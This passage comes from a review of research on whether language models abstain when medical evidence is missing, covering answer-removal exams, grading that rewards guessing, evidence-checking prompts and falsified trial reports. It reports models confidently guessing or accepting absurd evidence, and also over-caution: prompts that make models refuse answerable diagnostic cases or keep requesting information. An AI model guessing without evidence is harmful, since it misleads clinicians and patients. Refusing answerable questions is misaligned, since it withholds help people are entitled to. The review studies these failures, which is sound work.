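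Guo and colleagues conclude that models avoid options that admit weakness, but part of the pattern could also have a simpler explanation. "None of the Above" is the only one of the three that is plainly true. "I don't know" is false for a model that can recall the antidote, though picking charcoal instead is also wrong. The 25 percent is therefore a poor measure of how often GPT-5.2 would say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer.

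Giving models an option to abstain does not reliably help. Guo and colleagues found that adding "I don't know" to the answer options could make models choose wrong answers more often. But in *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that an explicit abstention option made models more uncertain and more likely to abstain on their benchmark, MedAbstain.

Unlike the other tests, MedAbstain leaves the correct answer in place and deletes key details from the question. In the overdose example, the deleted detail might be the name of the drug she took. The researchers measured a model's uncertainty by counting the answers it could not rule out. They used 30 percent of the questions to set the cut-off for ruling out an answer, so that the remaining answers should include the correct one at least 90 percent of the time.

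Adding the abstention option lengthened these lists more than deleting the key details did. Some of that difference is probably mechanical, since a fifth option gives each list one more possible member. Still, removing a detail as important as the drug's name should ideally lengthen the lists more than adding an option does.

Larger models did not do much better in MedAbstain. Guo and colleagues describe the effect of size as actively bad, on the basis of what they call the humility deficit:

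humility deficit = accuracy with the correct answer present − abstention rate with it removed

The deficit grew with model size in several families, but a larger deficit doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. If a small model answers 30 percent of intact questions correctly and abstains on 25 percent of the altered ones, while a large model scores 85 and 50 percent, the deficit rises from 5 to 35 points even though the large model is better at both tasks. The largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, abstained less often than random choice would, which is a better reason to doubt that size will solve the problem.

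Asking models to reason step by step raised abstention in CLEAR by an average of 2.4 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the set of questions. In MedAbstain, neither step-by-step reasoning nor worked examples had much effect.

Vague warnings also had little effect. Tahermazandarani and colleagues added notes to intact questions, the strongest of which said there might not be enough information to diagnose with certainty. GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from 0.91 to 0.90. The questions still contained every clinical detail and the correct answer, so a doctor who found nothing missing would also be right to ignore the warning. The researchers nonetheless treat the model's response as a failure.

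The safety prompt in the premature-closure study had the largest effect, cutting the average false-action rate on MedQA from 71 to 47 percent and Grok 3's from 75 to 29 percent. The prompt required a certain level of confidence before answering but, unlike some other prompts, did not require the model to check the evidence first. On a separate set of open-ended health questions that gave enough information, models asked for clarification or referred the patient elsewhere in about 3.5 percent of answers, with or without the safety prompt. The caution therefore did not seem to spread to questions that deserved a direct answer.

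### An exam question and an unstudied drug

The overdose question has a known answer, so a model needs medical knowledge to notice that the answer is missing from the options. A model with perfect knowledge would reject them all every time. When nobody has studied a drug's effect on the liver, the model has to recognise that there is no evidence, or at least none that it has read. A model could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

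When the correct option has been removed from an exam question, every guess is wrong. An unstudied drug, however, still has a true level of risk, so a model that calls it "low-risk" without evidence will often be right, and checking the answer against a key won't show that the evidence was missing.

Claude Opus 4.7 abstained on 19 percent of the altered MedQA questions, and its successor, Opus 4.8, abstained on 15.8 percent of the closed-book questions about the 38 drugs without direct evidence in the packet. GPT-5.4 abstained on 36 percent of the altered MedQA questions, and GPT-5.5 abstained on 33.3 percent of the same drug questions. The tasks are so different that the similarity in rates could easily be a coincidence, so it would be a mistake to use an answer-removal score to predict how a model will treat a new drug.

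The exam format itself may encourage models to answer. A student who finds no correct option usually assumes she has misread the question and picks the closest one. A pharmacist who asks a chatbot a question provides no list of options, so the format does not push the model to choose in the same way.

Tests with open-ended questions avoid this problem. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* includes 361 patient conversations that lacked important details, of which 181 seemed low-risk and 180 might be urgent. Under the ordinary prompt, models answered too soon in an average of 81 percent of the low-risk conversations and 19 percent of the urgent ones. But these rates reflect different standards. A model failed a low-risk conversation if it gave any direct answer without asking for clarification. In an urgent one, it only had to send the patient for care, which it could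 do without detecting that anything was missing.

Even with that reservation, the contrast matters for drug safety because a question about an obscure blood-pressure tablet contains no alarming symptom and so resembles the low-risk conversations.

Open-ended answers are also harder to score. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut off the second half of the last message in 50 health conversations and gave the rest to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Four models then judged whether each response dealt properly with the missing information, and three physicians, including Afrasyab, judged a sample of 50 responses. On that sample, the model judges rated an average of 24 percent of the responses too confident, while a majority of the physicians rated 46 percent too confident.

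The cuts were crude, and Afrasyab found that 14 of the 33 different prompts behind the sample could still be answered as they stood, so some of the 46 percent is debatable. But the gap between models and physicians was wider on the responses where he judged that the prompt had lost important clinical information. Studies that use models as judges, as the premature-closure study did for its conversations, may therefore report a smaller problem than a doctor would.

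### Why guessing pays

Under ordinary grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score is p if it answers and 0 if it abstains. A guess therefore never scores lower than an abstention, and on average it scores higher whenever p is above zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing because developers adjust them to score well on benchmarks that reward a confident guess over "I don't know". They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

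Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50 percent gives a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90 percent gives a penalty of 9. (For 75 percent the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

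| Chance that the answer is right | Ordinary grading | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| 50% | +0.5 | 0 | −4.0 |

With a threshold of 90 percent, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. At 80 percent confidence, a model's expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Under ordinary grading, wrong answers lose nothing, so the expected score for answering is +0.8 and the model should answer.

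That case resembles one in the liver-injury study, where always answering "low-risk" would match eight of the ten usable reference labels for recent drugs. Ordinary grading would give these answers 8 points out of 10. With the 90 percent threshold, they would earn 8 points and lose 18 for the two wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues admit that the ideal penalty for a mistake would depend on the harm it does, but say this is impractical because harm varies too much between uses. They prefer a threshold that everyone can see, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. A single threshold would be too blunt for a pharmacist, because wrongly calling a drug "low-risk" is much worse if the drug requires blood tests than if it is a skin cream.

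The argument is mathematical, and the paper includes no experiment showing that changing the grading stops a model from guessing. Evidence from other studies is mixed. The safety prompt's success suggests that models can abstain more than they do by default, which fits the idea that training has set their threshold for answering too low. But false-action rates ranged from 55 to 81 percent even though all developers face much the same benchmarks.

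Kim and Jung varied the stated penalty for a wrong choice from half a point to 2 points, and GPT-5-mini's error rate on questions it had reliably solved stayed at about 13 percent. This seems to be only weak evidence that penalties don't change behaviour, because the penalties were small compared with the 4 points for a correct answer. By the same arithmetic as before, answering is worthwhile above 20 percent confidence with a 1-point penalty and above 33 percent with a 2-point penalty, so an unsure model had little reason to abstain. The wording of the instruction had more effect. GPT-5-mini's error rate was 23.5 percent without the explicit statement that there might be no valid option.

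Kim and Jung also cite RiskEval, a study that found models often kept answering even when high penalties made abstaining the better choice. If so, telling a trained model about the penalty isn't enough. Kalai and colleagues would expect it to help more to change the benchmarks that developers train their models to do well on, but nobody seems to have tested this on drug-safety questions.

Once a correct answer such as acetylcysteine is removed, no guess can earn a point, and some answer-removal tests count abstention as correct. A model that calculated its expected score would therefore abstain. If grading explains the wrong choices, it can only be because models learned a habit of choosing an answer from thousands of questions that did have a correct one.

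Kalai and colleagues also trace errors about rare facts to a model's initial training, before any grading. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by reading them. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after initial training. A drug with a single published case of liver injury is similar, except that related drugs and chemistry give some clue to its risk.

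### Familiar names

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal features, or patterns of activity, that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to particular answers. They found a group of features that favoured declining to answer and were active by default when someone asked a question. When the model recognised a name, other features suppressed this default and let it answer.

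The model recognised Michael Jordan's name and answered basketball when asked which sport he plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it answered that it didn't know. The researchers then artificially activated the features for familiar names, and the model answered that Batkin played chess.

The mechanism can fail without interference. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. They attribute the error to the model recognising his name, which switched off the default "I don't know" even though it could not recall which papers were his.

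The same thing might happen with drugs. A model might answer a question about losartan's effect on the liver because the name is familiar from a great deal of training text about losartan and blood pressure. This would fit the higher abstention rates on little-known drugs in the liver-injury study. But it is only a hypothesis, because the experiments used a few questions about people and one model from 2024. A model could also abstain on obscure drugs because it has correctly learned how little is written about them.

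Researchers could use drug names to tell these apart, because drugs in the same class often have names with the same ending. Losartan and related blood-pressure drugs, for example, end in "-sartan". Researchers could invent two names, one with that ending and one without, and ask models about the liver risk of each. No evidence would exist for either, so if models abstained less often on the invented "-sartan", the familiar ending would be the likely reason.

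## Telling a model to check whether the evidence is sufficient

A pharmacist can change a chatbot's prompt but not its training. The safety prompt for exam questions and the firmer wording in the liver-injury study were only instructions to be more cautious, and they had mixed results. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) instead tested a prompt that makes the model examine the evidence before answering. The study is a single-author preprint funded by Kinvectum AB, a healthcare company that Afrasyab founded.

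### List, judge, then answer

The checking prompt instructs a model to list the evidence present, list the evidence missing, judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and then answer. If the evidence is insufficient, the model must avoid giving a definitive diagnosis or treatment. For example, if a doctor asks which drug to stop in a patient with jaundice but doesn't say what the patient takes, a good response would list the jaundice as present and the patient's medications as missing, and would not name a drug to stop. The standard prompt, used for comparison, instructs the model only to answer "as accurately and safely as possible".

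GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 each answered the same 300 cases under both prompts, which gives 1,200 pairs of answers. Half of the cases were questions that physicians had asked while treating patients, and Afrasyab had removed clinical details or made them vaguer in most of these. The other half were diagnostic cases, some complete and some without their test results, and health conversations that needed more context.

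An answer counted as unsafe overconfidence if it gave a definitive diagnosis, treatment or plan despite insufficient or contradictory information. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged every answer. The number it classified as unsafe overconfidence fell from 592 (49.3 percent) to 296 (24.7 percent).

| Model | Unsafe, standard prompt | Unsafe, checking prompt | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
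| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | 19.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 |
| All four | 49.3% | 24.7% | 24.7 |

The prompt also raised the share of answers that asked for missing information from 11 to 64 percent, but the share that identified the evidence Afrasyab had removed rose only from 8 to 19 percent. Apart from a few rewordings, he had removed or blurred something in at most 748 of the 1,200 pairs, so even if all the successes came from those pairs, the models found the gap in about 31 percent of them. The other requests were not necessarily useless, since asking for a liver test can be sensible even when the deleted detail was the patient's age.

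### Headings, instructions and forced commitment

A model acting as judge might score an answer higher just because it has a section headed "evidence missing". To test this, Afrasyab wrote two control prompts with the same four headings and ran them on 120 of the cases, which produced 480 answers per prompt.

| Prompt | Four headings | Instruction | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | Answer accurately and safely | 46.7% |
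| Neutral | Yes | State whether the information is sufficient, then answer | 37.7% |
| Checking | Yes | Avoid a definitive answer if the information is insufficient | 22.9% |
| Forced commitment | Yes | Give a definitive answer | 79.8% |

He attributes the 9.0-point difference between the standard and neutral prompts to structure, and the further 14.8 points to the instruction to abstain. The two necessarily add up to the full effect of 23.8 points, so the sum is not evidence for his explanation. The neutral prompt also asks whether the information is sufficient, and that question may matter more than the headings. Two paraphrases of the checking prompt, one without headings, worked about as well as the original on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

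The forced-commitment results show that the headings alone do not earn a good score, and that a checklist offers no protection if the prompt still demands a verdict. Under forced commitment, GPT-5.4-nano found a potentially harmful treatment in 31 percent of answers, compared with 13 percent under the standard prompt on the full set of cases. A hospital that adds an evidence checklist to a form but keeps a compulsory risk rating could get worse answers than it did without the checklist.

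### How much of the gain was real?

Claude Sonnet 5, a model from a different developer, scored the same 1,200 pairs with the same instructions and also found an improvement, but of 13.1 points instead of 24.7. Across all 3,534 answers that both models judged, GPT-5.4-nano rated 1,147 unsafe that Claude Sonnet 5 rated safe, and the reverse happened 15 times. Their kappa was 0.19, little better than chance. Some of the gap between 13.1 and 24.7 is unavoidable, because a judge that rates fewer answers unsafe to begin with has fewer to count as prevented.

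Physicians agreed more with Claude Sonnet 5, the more lenient of the two model judges. In a sample of 120 answers balanced across models and prompts, at least two of three physicians rated 6.7 percent of the answers unsafe, while GPT-5.4-nano flagged 44 percent. In a second sample, which included many answers on which the two judges disagreed, two physicians agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on all 46 disputed answers that they could judge. Afrasyab excluded the third physician's ratings of that sample because that physician called 88 percent of the answers unsafe and gave nearly identical explanations for most of them.

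The third sample was designed to contain more unsafe answers, and the physicians could judge 66 of its 72 answers. GPT-5.4-nano flagged all 6 that a majority of physicians judged unsafe, a sensitivity of 1.00, although with only six cases the true figure could be as low as 0.61. It also flagged about 27 of the 60 safe answers, so its specificity, the share of safe answers left unflagged, was 0.55.

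A judge with a specificity of 0.55 flags 45 percent of safe answers, so it would report at least 45 percent of answers as unsafe even if all were safe. GPT-5.4-nano reported only 24.7 percent under the checking prompt, so it must have flagged safe answers less often there than in the physicians' sample, which had many forced answers. If it also flagged safe answers less often than under the standard prompt, part of the measured gain came from answers that were safe under both prompts but flagged only under the standard one. The physicians' low rate of 6.7 percent also suggests this, because it leaves few unsafe answers for any prompt to prevent.

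The definition of the outcome may have contributed. Afrasyab defines an unsafe answer in one place as a definitive answer that neither states uncertainty nor asks for missing information, and in another as one that fails to do both. Under the second, broader definition, an answer that admits doubt but doesn't request a test is unsafe. Another sign of a problem is that GPT-5.4-nano labeled 64 percent of the standard answers to complete diagnostic cases unsafe, although those cases call for a definitive diagnosis.

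Model judges don't always err in the same direction, which makes their errors harder to correct for. In Afrasyab's study of shortened health conversations, they mostly erred on the lenient side. Even when all four judges approved a response, the stricter of two independent physicians agreed only 74 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 rated 14 percent of its own responses overconfident, while the other three judges rated 30 percent of them overconfident on average. By contrast, in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, a panel of models scored clinical safety more harshly than clinicians did.

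Model judges can agree very closely with physicians when the outcome is easy to see. It is easier to see whether a model has given in to a patient than whether it has dealt properly with a gap in the evidence. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models gave in to simulated emergency patients, and a panel of three model judges agreed almost perfectly with two physicians on this question in 95 conversations. But the panel never labeled a response as avoiding the issue, while one physician did so in 5 percent of conversations and the other in 11 percent.

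### Correct answers lost

A model that refuses every question would score perfectly on the safety measure, so Afrasyab also compared 330 pairs of answers on complete diagnostic cases. Correct diagnoses fell from 80.3 percent under the standard prompt to 50.3 percent under the checking prompt, and abstention rose from 12.7 to 46.4 percent.

GPT-5.5 lost 2 points of accuracy, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 7 and Grok 4.3 lost 10. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 58, falling from 75 to 17 percent correct as its abstentions rose from 18 to 82 percent. The four losses average about 19 points. The overall loss can be 30 only if Gemini accounts for 42 to 50 percent of the 330 pairs, so that figure overstates the loss for an even mix of the four models. Another small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the diagnoses, and no physician checked the grades.

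Unsafe overconfidence on complete cases fell by only 6.7 points, even though the prompt changed many answers to those cases. Afrasyab takes the small drop as a sign that the prompt acts mainly when information is missing, but the abstentions suggest otherwise.

Whether the prompt is worthwhile depends on how often questions lack evidence and how much worse an overconfident answer is than a lost diagnosis. If half of a hospital's questions lack evidence and GPT-5.4-nano's figures are accurate, the prompt is worthwhile with Claude Opus 4.8 when an overconfident answer does more than 0.16 times (7/43) the harm of a lost diagnosis. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the ratio is 1.9 (58/30), which many doctors might accept. If nine questions in ten are complete, Gemini's ratio rises to about 17. The true ratio is probably higher still, because GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 disagreed most about Gemini's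 answers, and the gain on incomplete cases may be much smaller than 30 points.

Newer models show the same kind of over-caution. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models 50 synthetic patient cases with 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the evidence, without telling them how much they had. A model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more item or refer the case to a clinician. Given all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in 50 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. When evidence remained, receiving the item it asked for made Qwen somewhat more likely to give a diagnosis than receiving a random item, but not reliably more accurate.

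### Better judgment or more reluctance?

Suppose a pharmacist has 100 drugs with no direct evidence in their packets and 100 drugs with plenty. She wants the model to abstain only on the first 100. The table shows invented results for three prompts.

| Prompt | Abstentions without evidence (of 100) | Abstentions with evidence (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 | 10 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
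| Reluctant | 90 | 50 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Discerning | 90 | 10 | 2.56 | 0 |

The reluctant and discerning prompts both cut unsupported answers from 50 to 10, so they would score the same on a test that used only the drugs without evidence. But with the reluctant prompt, the model also withholds 40 more useful answers than it does with the plain prompt.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these effects. It assumes that the model forms some impression of how badly evidence is lacking, and abstains when that impression passes a cut-off. Discriminability, d′, measures how far apart the impressions of the two groups of drugs lie. The criterion, c, measures where the cut-off sits, and a lower value means a greater readiness to abstain. If H is the abstention rate on drugs without evidence and F is the rate on drugs with evidence,

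d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50 percent, 1.28 for 90 percent and −1.28 for 10 percent. The plain prompt therefore has a d′ of 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28, and the reluctant prompt has the same d′, 1.28 − 0 = 1.28, so the two prompts differ only in their cut-off.

Afrasyab did not calculate d′ or c, but his figures allow a rough estimate. Under the checking prompt, correct abstentions rose from 32.8 to 66.9 percent of all answers in the main comparison, and abstentions on complete cases rose from 12.7 to 46.4 percent. With these rates as H and F, d′ falls from 0.70 to 0.53 and c falls from 0.79 to −0.17. However, some of the answers in the main comparison concerned complete cases. If all the correct abstentions came from the 952 pairs with incomplete information,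 d′ instead rises from 0.92 to 1.10 and c falls from 0.68 to −0.46.

Under either assumption, the criterion moved by about one unit and discriminability by less than 0.2, which suggests that the checking prompt mostly made the models more reluctant to answer. The estimate is crude because different judges scored the two rates on different sets of cases, and because it pools four models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved while losing few correct diagnoses, as would be expected if the prompt had made them better at judging whether the evidence was sufficient.

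### What system prompts change

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured d′ and c directly, but for harmful requests rather than unanswerable ones. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. They kept the requests the same and varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before the user's message. They used eight kinds of prompt, which prioritized answering, refusing, asking for clarification, checking the evidence and so on. They wrote each kind at three levels of explicitness, with three wordings per level, for a total of 72 prompts.

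Ten of the 13 models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. The other three (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) received no more than 30 requests because of cost, so their individual scores are imprecise.

The prompts mainly changed the criterion. It averaged 0.55 when the prompt put answering first and 0.30 when it put refusing first, and it shifted in the same direction in all 13 models. More explicit instructions lowered it from 0.51 to 0.44, and adding a rule for uncertain cases lowered it further to 0.36. Discriminability did not differ significantly across those three levels (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). It varied much more between models than between prompts.

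One kind of prompt, similar to Afrasyab's, put evidence first, with instructions such as "Do not guess when important information is missing." Discriminability under these prompts was 2.25, significantly lower than the 2.46 under prompts that put answering first. Checking the evidence did not necessarily confuse the models, because the scoring could also explain the difference. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, even when it was a reasonable reply to a suspicious request, so prompts that encourage such questions would lower the score for that reason alone. Discriminability was also low, at 2.28, under the prompts that put clarification first.

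Unsafe requests also differ from unanswerable ones. Developers train models extensively to recognise harmful requests, so a sentence in the prompt may add little. A model can more easily overlook a missing medication list, and having to write down what is missing could help it notice. The result is a good reason to doubt that a checking prompt improves judgment, but only a test with both answerable and unanswerable drug questions could show whether it does.

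*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used that kind of paired test on models that carry out tasks with software tools. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task the model should complete and a nearly identical one it should not, for example because a detail is missing or two records conflict. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each handled both tasks correctly in about 59 percent of pairs, but Gemini completed more of the tasks it should have (91 percent, against Claude's 77), while Claude abstained on more of the tasks it should not have completed (79 percent, against Gemini's 65). A prompt that encourages abstention would probably suit Gemini better, since Claude already abstained readily.

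### Using what the model already detects

Moving the cut-off is worthwhile if a model detects that a question is unanswerable but answers anyway. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports a score, calculated from a model's internal state just before it replies, that predicts whether the model will answer or abstain. The score separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but it still pointed to answering on an average of 27 percent of the unanswerable ones, ranging from 11 percent for one Qwen model to 41 percent for a small Gemma model. A more cautious cut-off would stop some of these answers, but also some good ones.

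Asking a model whether it can answer recovers only part of this information. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) measured how often a model's self-assessment was higher for a randomly chosen answerable question than for a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemma 2 2B scored 0.88, Llama-3.1-8B 0.81 and the Qwen models only 0.61 to 0.66. Readings of the models' internal states always scored higher, although much of their success is explained by differences in wording between the two sets of questions. A prompt that relies on a model's own judgment of whether the evidence is sufficient may therefore work for one model and fail for another.

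Training seems better at improving discriminability. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether it was wise to use a certain tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. They made some of these models more likely to act, without a significant change in discriminability, by adjusting the models' internal activity or training them to imitate the adjusted version. Training on the correct answers raised discriminability and also moved the criterion.

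The equivalent for drug safety would be a large set of packets, each with a correct verdict on whether it contains direct evidence. The liver-injury study has packets in roughly that form, but only 47, and a model trained on their verdicts would also learn to abstain wherever the search had failed.

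## Supplied evidence that is incomplete, conflicting or false

When a model is restricted to a packet of evidence, any fault in the packet can end up in the answer. The packets in the liver-injury study missed some direct evidence, but they contained real abstracts about the right drugs. A drug-information tool may also retrieve a page on the right subject that doesn't answer the question, two papers that disagree, or a record that is false. Researchers have tested models with packets like these, though mostly on questions other than drug safety.

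### An expert's explanation and a search result

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, put 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 open-weight models. The questions, a set called RadSaFE-200, describe scans in words, so no model had to read an image. Each model answered every question under six conditions:

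- closed-book, with only the question and its options
- clean evidence, a short explanation of why the correct answer is correct, written by a radiologist who knew the answer
- conflicting evidence, the same explanation plus one distracting or partly conflicting sentence that leaves the correct answer unchanged
- standard retrieval, the result of a single search of Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference
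- agentic retrieval, a report from a multi-step program that searched Radiopaedia for evidence on the options and summarised it
- long context, with retrieved passages filling the model's input limit

The models had to answer with the letter of one of the options, so the study can't show whether poor evidence makes a model abstain. It shows how often the models were wrong and how serious their mistakes were.

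Before the tests, the radiologist labeled every option by the harm it could do. A high-risk error is a wrong answer that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if a doctor acted on it. Dangerous overconfidence is a wrong, clinically risky answer that a model gives with a confidence of at least 0.80. The researchers did not ask the models how sure they were. They put each question to most models 20 times and calculated

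confidence = 1 − H / ln(k + 1), where H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here k is the number of options, and p is the share of replies that chose a given option. The extra 1 allows for replies with no valid letter. If all 20 replies agree, H is 0 and the confidence is 1. On a question with four options, 19 matching replies give a confidence of 0.88 and 18 give at most 0.798, so a model has to repeat the same wrong answer at least 19 times to count as dangerously overconfident. The score measures only how consistent the replies are, so a model can have a confidence of 1 even if every reply is wrong.

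The table gives averages over the 34 models. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Condition | Correct | High-risk error | Dangerous overconfidence | High-risk share of all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |
| Conflicting evidence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
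| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |
| Long context | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 41% |

Clean evidence raised accuracy by 20.6 points, but it came close to stating the answer, much like the reference labels that Shi and colleagues added to some of their packets. No hospital can have an expert who already knows the answer write an explanation for each question, so Wind and colleagues treat this condition as an upper limit. With real searches, standard retrieval raised accuracy by only 2.5 points and agentic retrieval by 4.6. Filling the input with more passages added half a point and made each answer take 50% longer.

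Agentic retrieval produced more correct answers than standard retrieval, but it also raised dangerous overconfidence back to the level seen when models answered from memory. Dangerous overconfidence was higher than from memory in 18 of the 34 models and lower in 14. The well-organised reports that agentic retrieval supplies may lead a model to settle on one answer whether or not the report is right. The models' average confidence in their high-risk errors was 93 percent with these reports and 88 percent from memory.

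The paper's title somewhat overstates its results. High-risk errors made up 40 to 47 percent of wrong answers in every condition, so they mostly rose and fell with errors in general. One distracting sentence raised high-risk errors by about a third, or fewer than two extra questions per model. Wind and colleagues stress the contrast with accuracy, which fell by only 1.6 points, but that fall means wrong answers rose by about a quarter, from 5.9 to 7.5 percent.

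They also calculate that the condition explains 45 percent of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family only 8 percent. This comparison favours the condition because two of the six conditions nearly supplied the answer. The labels are also uncertain, since a second radiologist agreed with the first on whether an option was high-risk in only 59.8 percent of cases. The true rate of high-risk errors could therefore be well above or below 12 percent, but the comparisons between conditions are more reliable because they all use the same labels.

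### Trials of things that are not treatments

Even the conflicting evidence in RadSaFE-200 supported the right answer. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models with evidence that no reader should accept uncritically. It began with 203 questions that systematic reviews had answered clearly. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with a treatment compared with an alternative, and comes with reports of the relevant trials, about two on average.

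The researchers then had GPT-5-mini replace only the treatment's name throughout the question and the trial reports, using a made-up word or the name of an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. For example, a trial of a blood-pressure tablet could become a trial of a toaster, with the same patients and results. The finished dataset, MedCounterFact, has 809 altered questions. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain".

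The models answered "uncertain" more often with no evidence than with the altered trials, which suggests that they could sometimes detect that something was wrong. Once they had the altered trials, they mostly gave the answers that the original trials supported, and it made little difference whether the supposed treatment was a made-up word or a poison. Mo and colleagues found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 responses.

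Instructing the models to be sceptical helped a little. Under that prompt, "uncertain" rates were generally below 40 percent, and replacing the real treatment never raised a model's rate by as much as 13 points on average. Telling the model that it was an experienced clinician made no difference. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check the written reasoning for signs that the models had noticed the problem. When the packet described a toxic substance as a treatment, up to 80 percent of responses showed no such sign.

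The models were not reliably safe without evidence either. They chose "uncertain" less often when writing freely than when picking one of the four answers. In one freely written reply, GPT-5-mini described the results of a comparison involving a toxic substance as though a trial had measured them.

A small experiment suggests how supplied evidence can override what a model has already learned. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish treatments from everyday objects using a model's internal state, then applied it to the word "toaster" in a trial report altered to present a toaster as the treatment. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labelled the toaster a treatment. This did not happen when the word appeared in randomly chosen sentences from other trials, so the cause seems to be the coherent account of a toaster trial rather than medical language in general.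 The experiment tested only one word in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Whether the models were wrong to follow the evidence depends on what replaced the original drug. A model whose training ended before a drug was named can't tell the drug's name from a made-up word, and a pharmacist who pastes in an abstract about that drug wants the model to use it. A model that rejected evidence about every drug with an unfamiliar name would be useless for new medicines. A trial of an unrelated medicine could also be genuine, because doctors do find new uses for old drugs.

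The models' answers about everyday objects and toxic substances are harder to excuse. The prompt asked what the supplied studies showed, and a model can report that without recommending anything. But a careful reader would add that the record must be corrupt, and the models' explanations had room for this. Mo and colleagues object that the models seem to draw no line between faithfulness to the supplied evidence and safety, though they do not claim to know where that line should be.

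A false record about a drug's safety would probably be much less absurd than a toaster trial. It might confuse two drugs with similar names, or come from a fabricated paper. A model would be less likely to detect such an error, and Windisch had already found that models' answers follow trial abstracts whose results have been reversed. The evidence-gated protocol would probably prevent a "low-risk" answer based on a false report of safety, but it would allow a "high-risk" answer based on a single false report of harm.

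### Does having documents make a model answer more?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models often fail to abstain when the evidence packet is incomplete. It calls a text sufficient for a question if the text supports a plausible and definite answer. An abstract on how well a drug lowers blood pressure is insufficient for a question about jaundice, while a report of three jaundiced patients might be sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so many of the altered trials in MedCounterFact are sufficient by this definition.

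They compared how often three models abstained on general-knowledge questions with and without retrieved text:

| Model | Abstention without retrieval | Abstention with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

The abstention rates for these 2024 models cover all the questions, including those that the retrieved text did answer, where retrieval is meant to reduce abstention. The rates therefore don't show that insufficient text makes a model answer more, although they have often been read that way. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed, and Gemini's rate of 100 percent without retrieval may reflect how it interpreted the prompt more than a lack of information.

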